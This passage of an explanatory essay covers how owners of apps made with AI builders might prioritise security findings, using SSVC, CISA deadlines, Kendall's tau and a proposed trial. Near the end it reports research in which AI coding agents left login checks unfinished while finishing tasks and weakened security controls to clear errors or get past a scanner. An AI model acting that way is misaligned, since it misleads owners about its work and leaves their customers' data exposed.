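### Actions instead of scores

That method is SSVC, which turns an analyst's answers about a flaw into an action instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists "Track*" and "Attend" between "Track" and "Act". "Track*" may call for closer monitoring, and "Attend" means repairing the flaw sooner than usual and involving supervisors. "Act" also involves the leadership, though in the salon one woman fills both roles.

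A version in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* is closer to her position, because it is for people who run software that somebody else supplies. It has four questions:

- Have attackers used the flaw, or is there at least a known way to use it?
- How exposed is the system?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How badly would it hurt people or the organisation's work?

The answers lead to "defer", "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" or "immediate". "Scheduled" means fixing the flaw during regular maintenance, and "immediate" can mean pausing normal business to fix it.

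This table hardly separates the salon's findings. A, B, C and D all have well-known methods of attack and are open to the internet. If the rater calls the human impact low or medium, all four come out as "scheduled". A moves up to "out-of-cycle" only if the rater calls the impact high, perhaps because a customer is hiding from a former partner. The salon has no regular maintenance, so a "scheduled" fix might never happen.

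Deadlines avoid that problem. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out the rules as a table of 16 combinations of answers. These are the rows that seem to fit the salon, none of whose first four findings is on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used:

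| Finding | Exposed to the public? | Can attackers automate it? | Technical impact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open customer table | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| B: changeable bookings | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| C: outage | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| D: missing browser setting | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |

B gets "no" for automation because, according to the agency's earlier guide (CISA, 2022), a login usually counts as a barrier. The salon's open sign-up form weakens that barrier, so another rater might say "yes" and give B 14 days as well.

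E isn't in the table because nobody can attack the live app through it. If someone entered it anyway, the answers would describe the package in general. A flaw that attackers already use, can automate and can turn into total control gets a three-day deadline and an investigation for signs of a break-in, even on a system the public can't reach, so E could end up first again. Before using the table, somebody has to check whether the flawed code runs in the live app.

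The deadlines don't fit the salon either. Fourteen days is a long time to leave 1,200 phone numbers exposed when the fix takes minutes. Federal agencies have many more systems to maintain, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that they have 180 days to begin meeting the new deadlines.

So an app builder would need its own table. Here is a simple version that a builder could try:

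1. Can an outsider reach the flaw in the live app? If not, put it under "when convenient".
2. Could the outsider read private data, change someone's records or spend the owner's money without first tricking a user? If so, put it under "now".
3. Could the outsider stop the app from working? If so, put it under "before the next update". Otherwise, put it under "when convenient".

These questions produce the salon list above, but that doesn't show that they work, because the salon's findings helped to shape them. A builder would have to test them on many other apps. The builder would also need a rule for ordering findings in the same group, such as putting the flaw that is easiest to exploit first.

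*Prompting the Priorities* (2025), a study of AI models that rank flaws, notes that people have to answer SSVC's questions by hand, which becomes impractical with thousands of flaws. A builder's software can answer some of these questions itself, because it can identify which packages run in the live app and request a table without logging in. The owner can answer the rest, such as whether a table holds private data.

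CISA deliberately left an "unknown" option out of its guide, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption when nobody has an answer yet. For example, if a table has a column called "phone", a builder should assume it holds private data until the owner says otherwise.

### Comparing an order with the experts' order

To test any of these lists, we can compare it with the reference order, A, B, C, D, E. Five findings make ten pairs. For each pair, we check whether the list puts the more urgent finding first. Here is the result for the CVSS order, with E first, A and C tied, then B, and D last:

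| Result | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A–B, A–D, B–D, C–D | 4 |
| Wrong | A–E, B–C, B–E, C–E, D–E | 5 |
| Tied | A–C | 1 |

*Kendall's tau-a* turns these counts into one number by subtracting the wrong pairs from the right ones and dividing by all the pairs:

(4 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.1

A perfect match scores 1, a reversed order scores −1, and random orders average 0. The CVSS list scores −0.1, so it is about as useful to the salon owner as a random order.

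This example shows how the method works. It is not evidence against CVSS, because the five findings are invented and one of them, E, accounts for most of CVSS's low score. Without E there are six pairs. CVSS gets four right, one wrong and one tied, so its score rises to (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5. With E moved to the end, the federal deadlines get seven pairs right, one wrong and two tied, for a score of (7 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.6. A different set of findings could easily reverse the comparison.

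Tau-a also has a weakness, because it counts every pair equally. Swapping A and B lowers the score as much as swapping D and E, though the second mistake hardly matters. The orders E, A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B, E both score 0.2, but the second puts two repairs ahead of the customer table instead of one. A tester should therefore also record how many repairs come before A.

To set the reference order, several experts should rank the findings separately, with full details of the app, before seeing any of the messages. If they disagree about the order of D and E, the tester can drop that pair and divide by nine instead of ten.

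### A trial with app owners

The scores calculated so far are for the lists themselves. A trial has to score what owners do with the lists, because an owner may see "critical" next to E, read that it is a package and start with A anyway.

The participants should be people who run an app made with an AI builder and can't read its code. A short screening task can check whether they can read code, since people don't always judge their own skills reliably. Each participant gets a practice copy of a small business's app, filled with invented customers, and a list of five findings. Using several businesses, such as a salon, a sports club and a shop, would keep the result from depending on one set of flaws.

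A computer assigns each participant at random to one of the four formats. The score and label lists run from the highest score to the lowest, as they would in a scanner, and the list of consequence statements appears in random order. Everyone gets the same repair buttons, because otherwise a format could produce better results just by making repairs easier.

A fifth group, which sees severity labels in the same order as the combination, is worth adding. The combination differs from the label list in both order and wording, so if the combination does better, nobody will know which change helped. If the fifth group does as well as the combination, the order mattered and the sentences added little.

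The participants rank the findings, rate their worry about each from 0 to 10, and then have time for only two repairs. They also get a second app whose only findings are D and E. The tester records these results:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Order | Kendall's tau-a between the owner's ranking and the reference order |
| Discrimination | Average worry about A and B, minus average worry about D and E |
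| Overall alarm | Average worry about all five findings |
| Needless shutdowns | Share of owners who take the second app offline |
| Serious findings left open | Share of owners whose first app still has A or B after both repairs |

Suppose an owner rates the findings 9, 7, 5, 2 and 1. The first two ratings average 8 and the last two average 1.5, so her discrimination is 6.5. Her overall alarm is the average of all five, 4.8. The test includes a second app because it is hard to judge whether a shutdown is an overreaction when the customer table is open. The second app has only two minor findings, so taking it offline is plainly an overreaction.

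For the last measure, the tester should retest the app rather than ask the owner whether she fixed the flaw, because the trial with German fitness blogs found that owners don't always do what they say.

The size of the trial depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose half the owners with severity labels start with A, and the combination would be worth adopting if it raised that to 65%. Comparing the combination with each of the other four groups means four chances of a false positive, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold than usual. With an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of owners needed in each group is:

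(2.50 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 237

The 2.50 comes from the stricter threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Five groups need 1,185 owners in total, or 1,395 to allow for about 15% dropping out. The 50% is a guess, and a small pilot would give a better figure.

A trial needs more people to detect changes in rare reactions. Detecting a rise in needless shutdowns from 5% to 10% would take about 614 owners per group. If a trial with 237 per group found no significant difference in shutdowns, that wouldn't show that a format is safe.

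University researchers would struggle to recruit that many owners, but a large builder could do it in its own product. It could then try the two best formats with owners of real apps and scan the apps again after a week and a month. The results should include owners who never opened the message, since a format that works only for attentive readers may do little overall. The test should not delay telling any group about a confirmed leak.

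### When to block instead of warn

Deng and colleagues argue that an AI agent should stop when it recognises a risk in the code it is writing and can't resolve it, rather than leave a warning or comment, however clear. In conventional software development, other people review the code and can delay a release. An owner who built her app in a few days has no such reviewers and can't review the code herself.

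In one of their examples, an AI agent built a login page and left a note in the code to add the password check later. It never added the check, and the app went live without it. Deng and colleagues found 50 flaws that began as unfinished tasks like this one, and rated 90% of them critical or high. Nobody wants a login that ignores the password, so the owner has nothing to decide in such a case, and the agent should refuse to call the task finished.

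A builder that blocked on every finding would have stopped nearly everyone, sometimes for no reason, because most of the apps in the audit had confirmed flaws and many other reports were false alarms.

An automatic test could remove most of those false alarms. In the same audit, the researchers rejected only about 8% of the findings that had passed the checking agent's test. A builder could reasonably block on findings that pass such a test, if an owner can get a quick second look when she thinks the scanner is wrong.

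Deng and colleagues reran tasks that had produced flaws and compared ways to keep flaws out of the code, though they didn't test blocking itself. With a short, ordinary request, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut this to 11.0%, and giving the agent a set of security instructions cut it to 11.9%. A builder can include such instructions in every request without the owner noticing, which leaves her fewer warnings to rank.

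Blocking could also cause new flaws. Deng and colleagues traced 100 flaws to repairs in which the agent removed a visible error by weakening a security control. An owner who can't publish on a Friday evening may tell the agent to "make it work", and the agent might get the app past the scanner without fixing the flaw. The builder should repeat the outside test before lifting the block.

Another limit of a block on publishing is that it stops only the next version of the app, while the salon's current version stays online with the customer table open. If the app has two serious flaws and the owner has repaired one, a strict block could delay that repair. The rule should allow any update that fixes a flaw without introducing a new one.

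Current products mostly let owners decide whether to publish an app with critical findings. Replit has a setting that blocks publication until somebody resolves or dismisses a critical issue. With the setting off, the app goes live and the finding stays on the list. Lovable usually lets the owner publish anyway. It has an optional block, but this is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces, where there may well be a security team. The salon owner would have to find the setting and switch it on.

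Lovable's optional auto-fix is similarly cautious. It handles up to three findings at a time, covers only critical database findings and flawed packages, and avoids changes that might break the app. For example, the right repair for finding A is to let customers see only their own record, but a careless version could also hide the list from the stylists who need it.

A sensible division of the work might look like this:

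| Situation | What the builder does by default | What the owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left a login or access check unfinished | Finishes the check before it completes the task | Nothing |
| A secret key is in the page's code | Blocks publication and moves the key | Nothing, though she may have to get a new key |
| A test shows that strangers can read or change customers' records (A, B) | Blocks updates that don't help, and prepares a repair | Whether the data is meant to be public, and which staff need it |
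| A package in the live app has a safe update | Updates it and tests the app | Nothing, unless the tests fail |
| The code suggests a flaw, but nobody has tested it | Tests it, and warns her in the meantime | Whether she can wait for the result |
| Someone could flood the site (C) | Warns her | How much protection is worth paying for |
| The missing browser setting (D) | Offers to add it | Whether another website is supposed to show her booking page |
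| The package never runs in the live app (E) | Updates it in the background | Nothing |

The secret key in the second row is not the database key that Supabase intends to be public.

The last column contains questions about the business, which the owner can answer without reading code. Different owners may rightly give different answers. A salon that takes most of its bookings by phone can leave finding C unfixed for longer than one that takes them all online. CERT/CC's SSVC also allows for such differences. One team may make a repair on schedule, while a team that tolerates less risk makes the same repair ahead of schedule.

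But "I accept this risk" means something different for A than for C. If a flood of requests takes the site offline, the owner loses her own bookings, and she is entitled to take that risk. If she leaves the customer table open, she risks exposing other people's phone numbers and appointments, and none of them agreed to that. For a confirmed leak of personal data, a builder could remove the "I accept this risk" button, keep the "This is intended" button, and ask her to confirm that the records are meant to be public.
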